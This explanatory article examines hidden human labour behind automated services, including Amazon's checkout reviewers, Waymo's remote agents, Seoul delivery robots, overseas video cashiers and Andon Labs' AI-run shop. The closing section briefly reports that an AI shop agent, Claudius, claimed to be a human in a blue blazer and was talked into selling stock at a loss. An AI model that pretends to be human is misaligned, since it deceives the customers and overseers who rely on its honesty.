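# Automated customer services and human exploitation: hidden labour, lost recourse and accountability

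## Automated services and the people they still depend on

An automated customer-facing service is a commercial service in which software, not staff, handles most dealings with customers. Examples include shops without cashiers, support lines answered by chatbots, delivery robots, and a few businesses in which an AI agent makes the daily decisions. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a payment card or a web browser. People still do much of the work in these services, though companies tend to present them as running by themselves. Critics complain that the companies hide these workers and that they exploit them, but a service may deserve only one of these complaints.

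Suppose a shopper walks out of a shop with no checkout, carrying a carton of milk. Cameras follow the carton, and software charges the shopper's account. If the footage is unclear, a worker in another country may decide whether the shopper took one carton or two. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* reports that reviewers in India checked some sales for Amazon's Just Walk Out system, and that Amazon disputes how many. An employee on site stocked the shelf that morning and will mop the floor if the carton bursts. The shopper also does a little of the cashier's job, since nobody else will check the receipt and contest a charge for a second carton. The dairy that supplied the milk agreed to sell to a shop, which is different from agreeing to bargain with a machine. *World's first AI store manager*, a short promotional broadcast page, describes an AI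 agent in San Francisco that haggled with its suppliers.

A person in the loop is anyone whose work, time or judgement the service needs to function, including the reviewer, the shelf-stacker, the shopper and the dairy's sales clerk. Only some of their work is hidden labour, meaning human work that a service needs but its customers do not hear about. The shelf-stacker's work is not hidden, for example, because customers can see it.

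Automated services can depend on outsiders who are easy to forget because no contract mentions them. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks walking alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul and interviewing the people around them. These included "involuntary contributors" such as motorcycle couriers, street cleaners and building managers, who share the pavement with the robots every day. One delivery driver had learned to move his cart aside at lunchtime, when two robots came through together. The robots honked or played a recorded request at people in their way, but steered silently around a barking dog. Both districts are state-backed test sites and the fieldwork was short, so the study is good evidence that this dependence occurs, but not of how common it is.

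### How much the software decides

The word "automated" covers very different arrangements. In the least automated, software assists a clerk, perhaps by suggesting a reply to a complaint, and the clerk can ignore it. In self-service, the customer uses the software without a clerk. In other services, software completes most transactions alone and passes the rest to a person. Customers can't see the share it passes on, called the escalation rate, so a shop that escalates one sale in a thousand looks the same to them as one that escalates half. The most automated arrangement is the AI manager, an AI agent that directs human staff and makes the daily decisions of a business. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, is run this way. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, regards the shop as marketing for the startup behind it.

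As software moves from assisting workers to managing them, the power to overrule shifts from the worker to the software. A clerk with an assistant program can correct a wrong price on the spot, but an employee under an AI manager takes instructions from the software and may need its permission to make the same correction.

"Fully automated" usually means that a service's decisions are automated, while people still do physical work. In Seoul, operators manually drove the robots to their waiting positions each morning, and shop staff carried the food outside and loaded it. *Automation Is a Myth* opens with a man who collects shared bicycles for the morning's commuters and remarks that people credit his work to the app. One exception is a beachside convenience store in Hong Kong where a humanoid robot is the only worker, according to ynet's *שולף מוצרים ומדבר בכמה שפות* (2026). If the pilot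 succeeds, the plan is to open 100 more. Owens (2026), in *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?*, described another convenience-store trial, in which people still do part of the robots' training. Physical work may well be automated too, but these are still trials.

### Ghost work, fauxtomation and heteromation

People have long suspected that some machines have a person inside. From 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing automaton, the Mechanical Turk, beat most opponents while a human player hidden in its cabinet moved the pieces. Amazon borrowed the name around 2005 for an online marketplace where companies pay people to do small tasks that software does badly.

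*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), by an anthropologist and a computer scientist, draws on a five-year study of four platforms, including that marketplace. Gray and Suri use "ghost work" to mean the paid human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems, which is hard to see and which companies often hide on purpose. Programmers reach these workers through an application programming interface (API), a fixed list of instructions that one program accepts from another. An ordinary API lets a programmer call on a processor, but with only slightly different instructions, Mechanical Turk's API lets the programmer call on a person and pay them automatically when the answer comes back.

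Gray and Suri follow one Uber ride to show how this works. Uber asks a driver for a selfie to confirm his identity. He had shaved off his beard the night before, so the selfie doesn't match the photograph on file, and the software suspends his account. It sends both pictures through a platform called CrowdFlower to a woman at a kitchen table in Hyderabad. If the timer on her screen runs out, she earns nothing. She decides that the eyes and dimples are the same and clicks "okay". The driver pulls up to the kerb, and neither he nor his passenger knows that she exists. Someone else then reviews her answer, and if it falls short, she isn't paid and has no meaningful opportunity to complain.

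Gray and Suri report that a check like this decided one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day. They imagined the scene based on time they had spent with workers like her, and did not watch this task themselves. The book's wider research includes more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from the United States and India.

Their larger claim is the "paradox of automation's last mile". Engineers hand a task to software, the software fails on some cases, and people handle those instead. Once the software has learned those cases, the engineers attempt something more ambitious, and people are needed for the new failures. Many of the book's 2019 examples of what software cannot do are now out of date, but that is consistent with the paradox, which predicts that the boundary between human and automated work will keep moving. It does not predict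 how many people will be needed. One service could end up escalating almost no cases to people while another still hires thousands of reviewers. A review on the legal site Jotwell also notes that Gray and Suri sometimes apply the term "ghost work" to platform workers of every kind, although its real subject is the unseen people who support AI.

The term fauxtomation comes from Astra Taylor's *The Automation Charade* (Logic Magazine, 2018). Taylor's main example is the McDonald's touchscreen kiosk, which a former chief executive of the company had cited as proof that higher wages would lead to automation. Taylor saw very little automation in the company's promotional video. Customers entered their own orders, unpaid, while employees stood nearby and brought out the meals. Taylor argues that calling this automation serves employers because the label implies that workers are replaceable and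 accustoms everybody to the idea that unpaid work has no value. Fauxtomation usually refers to human labour that is hidden to make machines seem more capable than they are. The kiosk fits that definition awkwardly, because customers can see that they are entering the orders themselves.

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term, heteromation, fits the kiosk better. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they argue that older automation tried to keep people out of the system at nearly every point, whereas heteromation pushes critical tasks back onto end users, without whom the system would not run. Nardi and Ekbia (2017), in *Automation and Heteromation*, include scanning one's own groceries, writing online reviews, playing computer games, volunteering for citizen science and doing piecework on Mechanical Turk, all of which give organisations economic value in return for little or no money. The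 concept therefore addresses profit in a way the other two do not, and it covers customers as well as workers. However, it is so broad that it does not distinguish a gamer playing for enjoyment from a pieceworker who needs the money for rent. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, apply it more narrowly, to the low-paid people who label data and moderate content for AI systems.

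### What counts as exploitation

Most philosophers use "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage of someone and gaining from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from exploitation that benefits both sides. The second kind is more puzzling and matters more for paid work.

Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker consents and is far better off than if the seller had never come by, yet the seller seems to have done something wrong. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer resolved this by using two baselines. The hiker gains compared with no sale but loses compared with a sale on fair terms. The same reasoning applies to a remote worker who would rather earn two dollars an hour than nothing. She consents to the work and benefits from it, but neither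 fact shows that the pay is fair.

It is harder to say what price would be fair. Requiring an equal split of the gains gives an absurd answer here. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the sale creates gains of about $1 million, of which the seller takes a tenth of one per cent. By that test, the hiker is exploiting the seller. Wertheimer instead proposed the price that the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, without undue pressure or unequal information. Critics reply that pressure is not always unfair, since someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich without being wronged. Still, Wertheimer's test is of some use in judging task platforms. A worker who must claim a job within seconds or lose it, and who cannot contest a rejected answer, is not in a market much like the one he described.

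Background conditions also matter, though perhaps less than people assume. Matt Zwolinski calls exploitation structural when unjust background conditions cause it, but he denies that every profit from injustice is exploitation. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down exploits nobody. A rescuer who demands a stranded traveller's entire wealth exploits the traveller, even if the traveller's own bad planning caused the trouble. On this view, whether a company exploits the people it hires depends on the terms it offers, not merely on whether jobs are scarce.

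Zwolinski and others have also debated a more awkward argument, the "non-worseness claim". It holds that if a company has every right not to hire someone, hiring them cannot be morally worse than not hiring them, provided that both sides consent and benefit and no third party is made worse off. Most writers on exploitation think the claim is false, but they disagree about why. Automated services can fail the condition about third parties, as with the driver in Seoul who moved his cart but had no part in any bargain.

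Benjamin Ferguson adds that a party exploits another only if it believes, or ought to have believed, that its gain wrongs them. Without this condition, he argues, nearly every imperfect bargain would count as exploitation and the charge would lose its force. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, drops unfairness from the definition and defines exploiting people as using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This is typically degrading but not unjust by definition. The unfairness account is more useful for judging companies, because almost every employer makes use of somebody's need for money and Wood's definition would therefore cover nearly all of them.

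### Unseen work, deception and malfunction

Many decent jobs are invisible to the customer. Gray and Suri call on-demand work "neither inherently good nor bad", and the workers they interviewed hoped it would let them choose their hours, stay near their families and avoid hostile workplaces. Many also saw few other options. Prospect's *Ghost work is taking over the world* (2021) quotes Kelsey Tucker, a Colorado woman who took up task work after losing her job and earned at most $60 a day. She liked acting as a mock juror for law firms so much that she thought it might lead to a career. Joan, a worker in Houston whom Gray and Suri interviewed, made roughly $40 in an average ten-hour day. If Joan's case is exploitation, it is because of her low pay and lack of alternatives, not because customers don't see her.

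Some critics treat hidden work and exploitation as the same thing. An essay from the Social Science Research Council says that the development of AI has rested on the exploitation of workers and users, and calls their labour ghost work. *Digital Labor* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025), a review of 143 papers, defines ghost workers partly by conditions that often lack fair compensation. This definition partly assumes that hidden work is exploitative. Invisibility matters as a cause of exploitation, since customers cannot object to the pay of someone they have never heard of. But each claim of exploitation still needs evidence that the pay or the terms are bad.

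Deception about automation wrongs the customer rather than the worker. Scientific American reports that X.ai promoted an automated assistant for scheduling meetings while human trainers reviewed almost all of the incoming email. Customers had reason to feel cheated whatever the trainers earned. The same article mentions a comedy special supposedly made by an AI imitating the late George Carlin, though a person had written the jokes. The special misled audiences, but nobody has suggested that the writer was underpaid. The McDonald's kiosk, by contrast, openly moves work onto customers.

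Exploitation requires gain, and a company gains nothing from a malfunction alone. When a parked bicycle blocks one of the Seoul robots, the robot waits until somebody moves the bicycle, and the operating company gets nothing from the delay. That would change if the company noticed that passers-by reliably clear the way and cut its field staff as a result. The fault would be the same, but the company would knowingly be saving money by relying on other people's effort.

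Any automated service therefore raises the same questions: who gains, who loses, who knew, who could refuse, and who had recourse when something went wrong. Recourse is a customer's or worker's practical ability to have someone with authority review a decision and correct it. Cheon and Shin's fieldwork in Seoul gives mixed answers. Shop owners gained publicity and, in some cases, slightly higher sales, while their staff had to load the robots and deal with alerts that kept sounding until somebody opened the lid. The company's field operators knew how much help the robots needed, because part of their job was to hide in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders. Owners could switch off robot orders at busy times, but pedestrians had no way to refuse the robots. One owner, whose regular customers included the robot company's employees, had also found it hard to turn down the original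 proposal. Another problem was late deliveries, when one owner said the shop had to make the call.

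## How remote workers complete services sold as automatic

Automated services mostly pass work to people through a fallback, a routine for cases the software cannot settle alone. In a shop with no checkout, for example, cameras record a hand leaving the shelf, and the software has to work out whether it took one carton of milk or two. It gives each answer a confidence score, perhaps 0.80 for two cartons and 0.20 for one. If the higher score is above a threshold set by the company, say 0.95, the software charges the shopper without help. At 0.80, it sends the clip to a queue, where a reviewer watches it, usually under a time limit, and picks an answer. The shopper gets the same kind of receipt either way. The company stores the reviewer's answer with the clip, and its engineers use both to train the next version of the software, which should then need help with fewer similar clips.

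This routine catches only mistakes that come with a low score. If the software gives a score of 0.99 to "two cartons" when the shopper took one, no reviewer sees the clip, and the shopper has to spot the extra charge. A company can find some of these errors by having people check a random sample of the high-scoring answers. Reviewers also make mistakes, and their wrong answers go into the training data as if they were right.

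Where to set the threshold depends largely on money. Suppose a review costs 25 cents and an overcharge costs the company $5 in refunds and lost business. If reviewers always get it right, a review is worth paying for when the chance of a mistake is above 5%, so the company should escalate any case where the software is less than 95% sure. But an overcharge only costs the company $5 if the customer notices and complains. If half of customers don't, the average cost falls to $2.50, and only cases below 90% are worth reviewing. The company therefore has less reason to check bills when customers find it hard to complain.

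### The arithmetic of escalation

Two formulas describe what people add to the cost of a service:

Cost per transaction = machine cost + (escalation rate × human cost per review)

Staff needed = transactions per hour × escalation rate × hours per review ÷ share of time staff are busy

In an invented example, a service handles 10,000 transactions an hour, each human review takes three minutes (0.05 hours), and reviewers are busy 80% of the time. If the software sends 70% of transactions to reviewers, the company needs 10,000 × 0.7 × 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or about 438 reviewers on duty at any moment. If it sends 5%, the company needs about 31. A service that runs around the clock needs at least four times as many on its payroll, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40 of them.

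Suppose the machine costs 2 cents per transaction and a reviewer costs the company either $4 or $20 an hour. Including idle time, each review costs 25 cents at the lower rate and $1.25 at the higher one.

| Escalation rate | Reviewers on duty | Cost per transaction at $4 an hour | Cost per transaction at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 438 | 19.5 cents | 89.5 cents |
| 5% | 31 | 3.3 cents | 8.3 cents |

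Moving the reviews to a low-wage country saves 70 cents a transaction at the high escalation rate but only 5 cents at the low one. Cheap labour therefore saves the most money while the software is still poor, and it can let a company sell a service years before the software could run it alone. Irina Raicu, director of the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies seem to use hidden workers as an interim step while the automation improves.

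The 20% of time when reviewers are idle helps them absorb surges in escalations. At full capacity, 31 reviewers can finish 620 reviews an hour, and 500 arrive in a normal hour. If the escalation rate doubles to 10% for one hour, 1,000 cases arrive and 380 are still waiting at the end of it. Once arrivals return to normal, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 120 cases an hour, so clearing it takes about three more hours. That delay may be acceptable for a shopping receipt, but not for a car stopped at a junction.

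### Amazon's Just Walk Out

The best-known human fallback is the one behind Amazon's Just Walk Out. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* explains that shoppers scan a payment method at the entrance, and cameras and weight sensors track what they take. In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system as of mid-2022. Their jobs included labelling images and videos to train the model and double-checking some transactions. An anonymous source who had worked on the technology told the site that the system needed as many as 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales. Press reports put Amazon's internal target at about 50 reviews per 1,000 sales.

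The figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales comes from one unnamed person, and Amazon disputes The Information's account of how the system works. The figure may not mean that people reviewed 70% of sales, since a large basket might need several reviews. The number of workers is also disputed, but there is less disagreement about what they did. Amazon acknowledged to The Information that staff in India label footage and validate some transactions.

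The Information's story drew little attention in 2023. It went viral the following April, after *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (Day, 2024) reported that the company would remove the system from its Fresh grocery stores as it remodelled them. Online commentators combined the two stories, and many came to believe that Just Walk Out had simply been people in India watching shoppers over a video link. The Information published a column complaining that its year-old reporting had spread in distorted form.

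Amazon (2024) replied that reports of reviewers "watching from afar" were untrue. It said its associates annotate real and AI-generated shopping data and do not watch live video to produce receipts. It told Scientific American that "far fewer" people did this work than the press had reported. The denial is compatible with the original story, because reviewers could check unclear sales from recordings rather than live video. But in its post, Amazon described the work only as labelling and annotation, omitting the transaction checks it had already acknowledged.

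Amazon's sales figures allow a rough test of the two accounts. By April 2024 it had sold over 18 million items in Just Walk Out stores. A thousand people who only did three-minute reviews, and were busy 80% of the time, would complete about 32 million reviews in one year. If the 18 million covers every store, reviewing 700 of every 1,000 sales would have left them with far too little work. The reviews may have taken much longer than three minutes, but it seems more likely that the staff spent most of their time labelling, which would support Amazon's description of the job.

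Amazon said it removed the system from its grocery stores because people doing a big weekly shop want to see a running total and weigh their produce. It replaced the system with the Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen, on which customers scan their own items. This moved some of the work from reviewers to shoppers, who know they are doing it. Sources differ on how many stores were affected. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives 47 Fresh stores across the United States and Britain, while Nawrocki (2026), in *After Retail Closures, Amazon Pivots on Just Walk Out Technology*, says that 27 of 44 had the system at its peak.

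In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all 72 of its Fresh and Go stores, including 14 Go shops by Fortune's (2026) count. It still sells the technology to more than 360 outside locations, such as hospitals and sports arenas, in five countries, up from about 140 in April 2024. It also uses the technology in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its North American warehouses. People buy only a few things at a time in these small shops, which should make each sale easier for the software to interpret. But Amazon told Scientific American in 2024 that it could not disclose reviewer numbers, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to its target.

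### What Waymo's remote agents control

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, began as a Google project in 2009 (Peña, 2026, *Written Testimony*). When one of its cars encounters an ambiguous scene, the driving software sends a question to a pool of human agents, and the system assigns it to one certified for that type of question. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Ed Markey of 17 February 2026, some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is empty or clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The car needs an answer within seconds, and the agent usually gives one in that time before returning to the pool. The software can use the answer or reject it.

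Unlike in the shop's fallback, the car's software keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Waymo also has its cars request help in some situations where they could confidently proceed without it, as an extra check.

Waymo's remote agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate the cars. They come closest with a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, which a specially trained agent could use to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph. Waymo had never used it outside training. A senior group called the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing.

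At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Senator Markey asked Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, where the company's remote agents were, and Peña said some were in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," Peña said, in an exchange reported in SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Markey called overseas influence on American vehicles a safety issue. Thirteen days later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo said roughly half of the agents worked in two Philippine cities, where it hires through vendors, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

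The fleet averaged about 2,400 rides an hour, and 70 agents have 4,200 working minutes in that time, so they can give each ride at most a minute and three-quarters on average. A taxi driver works for the whole trip, so Waymo has removed most of the driving labour. This limit is much less useful for judging how often people step in, because if each request took an agent ten seconds, there would be time for ten requests on every ride.

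Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their agents intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about the software because so many resolve themselves. The second argument is reasonable, but Markey had allowed for it by also asking what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which Waymo did not disclose either.

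The phrase "advice, not control" also understates how much an agent's answer can affect the car. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its stop arms out. The car's software sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers passed the same bus. The agent did not steer the car, but the one-word answer decided whether it broke the law, and the software's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the violation.

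Markey's office asked whether the agent in the incident had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, where Waymo's agents hold Philippine licences and messages take about 250 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 150 for the American centres. The case is evidence that remote agents can make serious mistakes, but it doesn't support the idea that moving the work back to the United States would solve the problem.

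Agents also do more than answer the software's questions. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car struck a pupil on foot, causing minor injuries, another agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the delays added to congestion on streets already jammed. In the terms of the earlier example, the escalation rate jumped across the whole fleet in the same hour, producing more requests than the spare staff could handle.

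Other people largely bore the consequences. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and agreed with officials that it relied too much on police and fire crews to move its disabled cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order, which is hard when the system treats each car's request as a separate problem.

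Waymo's remedy was to give the software more information about power cuts so that it could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests and shortens the queue, but it also means that a person checks the decision at fewer junctions. Zoox, a rival, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out of service, or brings in more staff, when the agents have too much to do. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the San Francisco episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation.

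Other companies differ on whether remote agents may drive a vehicle or only give it guidance. Tesla's agents may take direct control of a robotaxi at up to 10 mph when everything else has failed. Aurora has designed its driverless truck system so that nobody can drive a truck remotely. If an agent does not respond, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

### Hours, scores and wages

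Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain before returning to live work. The company tests 45% of agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. It also describes a wellness programme and says that tired agents can log out, after which the system sends their work to someone else. Only the agents can say whether they feel free to do so, and the letter gives their client's account. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, spent several days at one of the sites, but its audit examined training, safety and whether the work counted as remote driving.

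The letter does not give the agents' pay. Conditions elsewhere vary. Aurora's agents are employees, all in the United States, who can receive bonuses and shares, but they work 12-hour shifts. Tesla's agents sit for about seven and a half hours a shift. Waymo's Philippine agents probably have the least in common with a taxi driver's old job, because they work for a vendor on another continent from the passengers.

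Better software should reduce the total number of these jobs. Researchers at George Washington University modelled the replacement of ordinary taxis with robotaxis, using interviews with 27 experts and observations of working services. They estimated that frontline jobs would fall by between 57% and 76%, and that the remaining jobs would tend to pay more (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). The range depends on assumptions about how many vehicles each worker can support, a number companies are reluctant to reveal. Displaced drivers may also live far from the new jobs.

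### Robots in streets, shops and homes

Delivery robots can need far more help than driverless cars. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin found that operators followed the robots along their routes, wearing casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. They used phones and controllers to change a robot's route or speed and deal with faults. Afterwards they photographed the robot's dashboard to record how far it had travelled. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". A robot with a person walking behind it saves little or no labour compared with a courier, so the arrangement only makes sense as a trial or a demonstration. The deception went beyond failing to disclose the operators, since they also hid from customers.

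Shop staff in Seoul also did extra work. They had to watch an app separate from the till. When an order was too big for one robot, they split it and summoned another with an "SOS" button, whereas a motorbike courier would have hung the drinks on the handlebars.

In Tokyo, robots restock shelves in the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson convenience stores while workers in Manila monitor them day and night. The Tokyo startup Telexistence makes the robots, and Astro Robotics employs the workers. If a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and picks it up with joysticks, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, which quotes an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarizes the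 same investigation, reports that the staff of about 60 intervene about 4% of the time and earn between $250 and $315 a month.

The French site Aruco adds that one operator can supervise up to about 50 robots. If each robot needed help for 4% of its working time, an average of two in 50 would need it at any moment, which is more than one person with a headset could manage. Either the 4% refers to the share of tasks that need help, most of which take only a moment to fix, or operators seldom supervise as many as 50 robots.

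There is a serious case for this work because Japan has too few workers and has been cautious about immigration, and a Filipino operator can hold a job in Tokyo without leaving home. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presents Astro Robotics as a way for Filipinos to gain new skills, though the article largely repeats the company's view. But the operators' corrections also train AI systems that should eventually work without them, as was true of Amazon's labellers, so the promise of a career in robot operation is hard to judge. The skill may be valuable elsewhere, or it may no longer be needed once the systems stop making the errors that operators correct.

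Humanoid robots let remote workers do jobs that need a whole body. *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, a news report reposted by the University of Georgia, describes workers at IO-AI Tech, a startup near Shenzhen, who wear headsets and motion-tracking gear to control humanoids intended for factories and convenience stores. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, it also planned for remote operators to take over chores the robot had not yet learned, with the owner's approval.

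### The people on camera

Remote workers can only help by viewing what the machine captures, which usually includes people. Amazon says that Just Walk Out collects no biometric information and identifies each shopper by a temporary code that disappears when they leave. This limits what the company can link to a name, but its staff can still see shoppers because they annotate real shopping data as well as artificial footage.

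Waymo's agents sometimes look inside the cabin to check whether it is empty or clean. The company bans personal devices from the operations floor and limits each agent's account to the features the agent is certified to use. Zoox says that its agents have no access to riders' personal information and may not take sensitive material out of the building. Tesla's agents can talk with passengers over an audio link when a passenger asks for help. Markey's office worries that overseas centres, which only Waymo has, may come under foreign data-protection rules instead of American ones.

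Rules like these mainly protect against leaks and don't address consent. Passengers have at least agreed to the company's terms, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car hasn't agreed to anything. Consent is harder still with a humanoid robot at home. The operator has to see the laundry to fold it, but the cameras may also show a prescription on the table or a visiting child, and the owner who approves the session can't consent for guests.

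### Remote workers whom customers can see

Some companies show customers the remote worker on a screen. At Sansan Chicken in Manhattan, a cashier in the Philippines, more than 8,500 miles away, greets customers over video. A customer who ate there in April 2024 placed his own order at a kiosk while the cashier was available to help and controlled the restaurant's sales system. He found her friendlier than the average New York cashier, and the screen let him tip her. Rogelberg (2024), in *The future of fast food service?*, confirmed with Happy Cashier, which supplies the service, that it hires in the Philippines. At drive-throughs run by Presto Automation, customers heard an AI voice, but people were doing much of the work.

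Similar restaurants pay their virtual cashiers $3.75 an hour. Mohammad Rahman, a management professor at Purdue University, calls this a pittance in the United States but a substantial wage in the Philippines. It comes to about $600 a month, or 33,900 pesos, compared with a median Filipino wage of 18,400. At the same exchange rate, the people who run Tokyo's shelf-stacking robots earn between about 14,000 and 18,000 pesos a month, below the median. On these figures, there is a stronger case that the robot operators are exploited than that the cashiers are, though this also depends on what else the operators could earn in Manila with their skills.

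The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a different worry with Rogelberg. Remote cashiers can fill vacancies when local workers are scarce, but they can also take jobs from people in New York who depend on the minimum wage. Those people have no part in the agreement between the restaurant and the cashier.

Tokyo's DAWN café is open about its remote workers because conversation with them is a large part of what it offers. Ory Laboratory, a Japanese robotics company, opened the café in 2021 to give work to people whose disabilities or illnesses keep them at home. The workers, whom the café calls pilots, serve customers through robots called OriHime. Some can barely move and control their robots with their eyes. If the café passed the robots off as AI, customers would lose most of what they came for, and the pilots would lose the customers' company and credit for their own work.

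Telling customers that a remote worker is involved ends the deception and lets them decide whether they mind a stranger seeing them. It may also help workers directly, since customers won't tip a cashier they think is software. But being visible is also a burden. A cashier on video has to smile through a shift, so some people would reasonably prefer to review clips, where no customer sees them.

Disclosing that people do the work does not by itself raise their pay. The clearest example is Freshii, a Canadian restaurant chain that used a video-cashier system called Percy from as early as 2022. Customers could see the cashiers on screen but could not tell where they were or what they earned. The Toronto Star revealed that some were in Nicaragua earning $3.75 an hour, while Ontario's minimum wage is $16.55. The employment lawyer Jonathan Pinkus told the paper that the arrangement was legal because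 a company need only follow the labour standards of the country where the worker is. After sharp criticism, Freshii dropped the service in August 2023, though it gave a change of ownership as the reason. The cashiers lost this work, and the publicity about their pay had not led to a raise.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill on driverless cars that would set standards for where remote agents work, how fast their connections are and what qualifications they need. It would also require companies to report on their use of these agents. Here too, the standards don't cover the agents' pay or how long they have to answer.

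## Shops and cafés run by AI managers

Software manages the workers at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, and Andon Café in Stockholm, which both opened in April 2026. Waymo's remote agents, by contrast, answer queries from the software but have human bosses. Andon Labs, an AI research startup with a team of eight, runs the shop and café as public experiments. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, gives the company's aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

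The two businesses follow Project Vend, in which Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, a newer model with better tools later ended most of the loss-making weeks, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and imposters.

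### What the agents control

For Andon Market, the lab signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude, but reports differ on the version. The Next Web lists Sonnet 4.6 and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) lists Opus 4.8, so the lab may have changed models.

Luna can use the shop's bank account, email, bookkeeping and security cameras, and it can hand tasks to subordinate AI agents. Its prompt, the model's standing instructions, directs it to work proactively around the clock and make its own decisions, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Staff mostly reach it through the messaging service Slack, and customers use a blue telephone. Luna set the prices and opening hours and chose the stock, which includes candles, games and books about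 the dangers of AI.

People at the lab built the technical systems, opened Luna's bank and email accounts and gave it a list of priorities before the launch, such as hiring someone to run the shop day to day. They still approve significant purchases, NBC News reports. Lukas Petersson, who founded the lab with Axel Backlund, told NBC that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to about $100,000, which is hard to reconcile with those approvals.

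Luna gives its own account of this division of work in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post answering sceptics on the forum Hacker News. It reports making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and refers broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". One sceptic had asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI's. Examples that Luna chose and described itself are much weaker evidence than logs would be.

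The shop has not made a profit. It had lost $13,000 by late April, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Schäfer, citing Der Spiegel, reports that just under $62,000 of the budget remained by mid-September. By then the shop had sold about 800 products for a total of $25,000, while the computing for Luna had cost about $26,000. On average, each product therefore sold for about $31 and required about $32.50 of computing, not counting what the shop paid for it. The computing also cost more than paying a full-time clerk for the same four or five months at $24 an hour, the highest rate Luna pays.

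These figures probably leave out some of the costs. The balance fell by $38,000 and the shop took in $25,000, so it spent about $63,000. If that includes computing and four months' rent at a reported $7,500 a month, only $7,000 is left for stock, furniture, a mural and all wages. Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills from other funds. The shop's real losses are therefore larger than the published ones, but the staff's wages may not depend on its sales.

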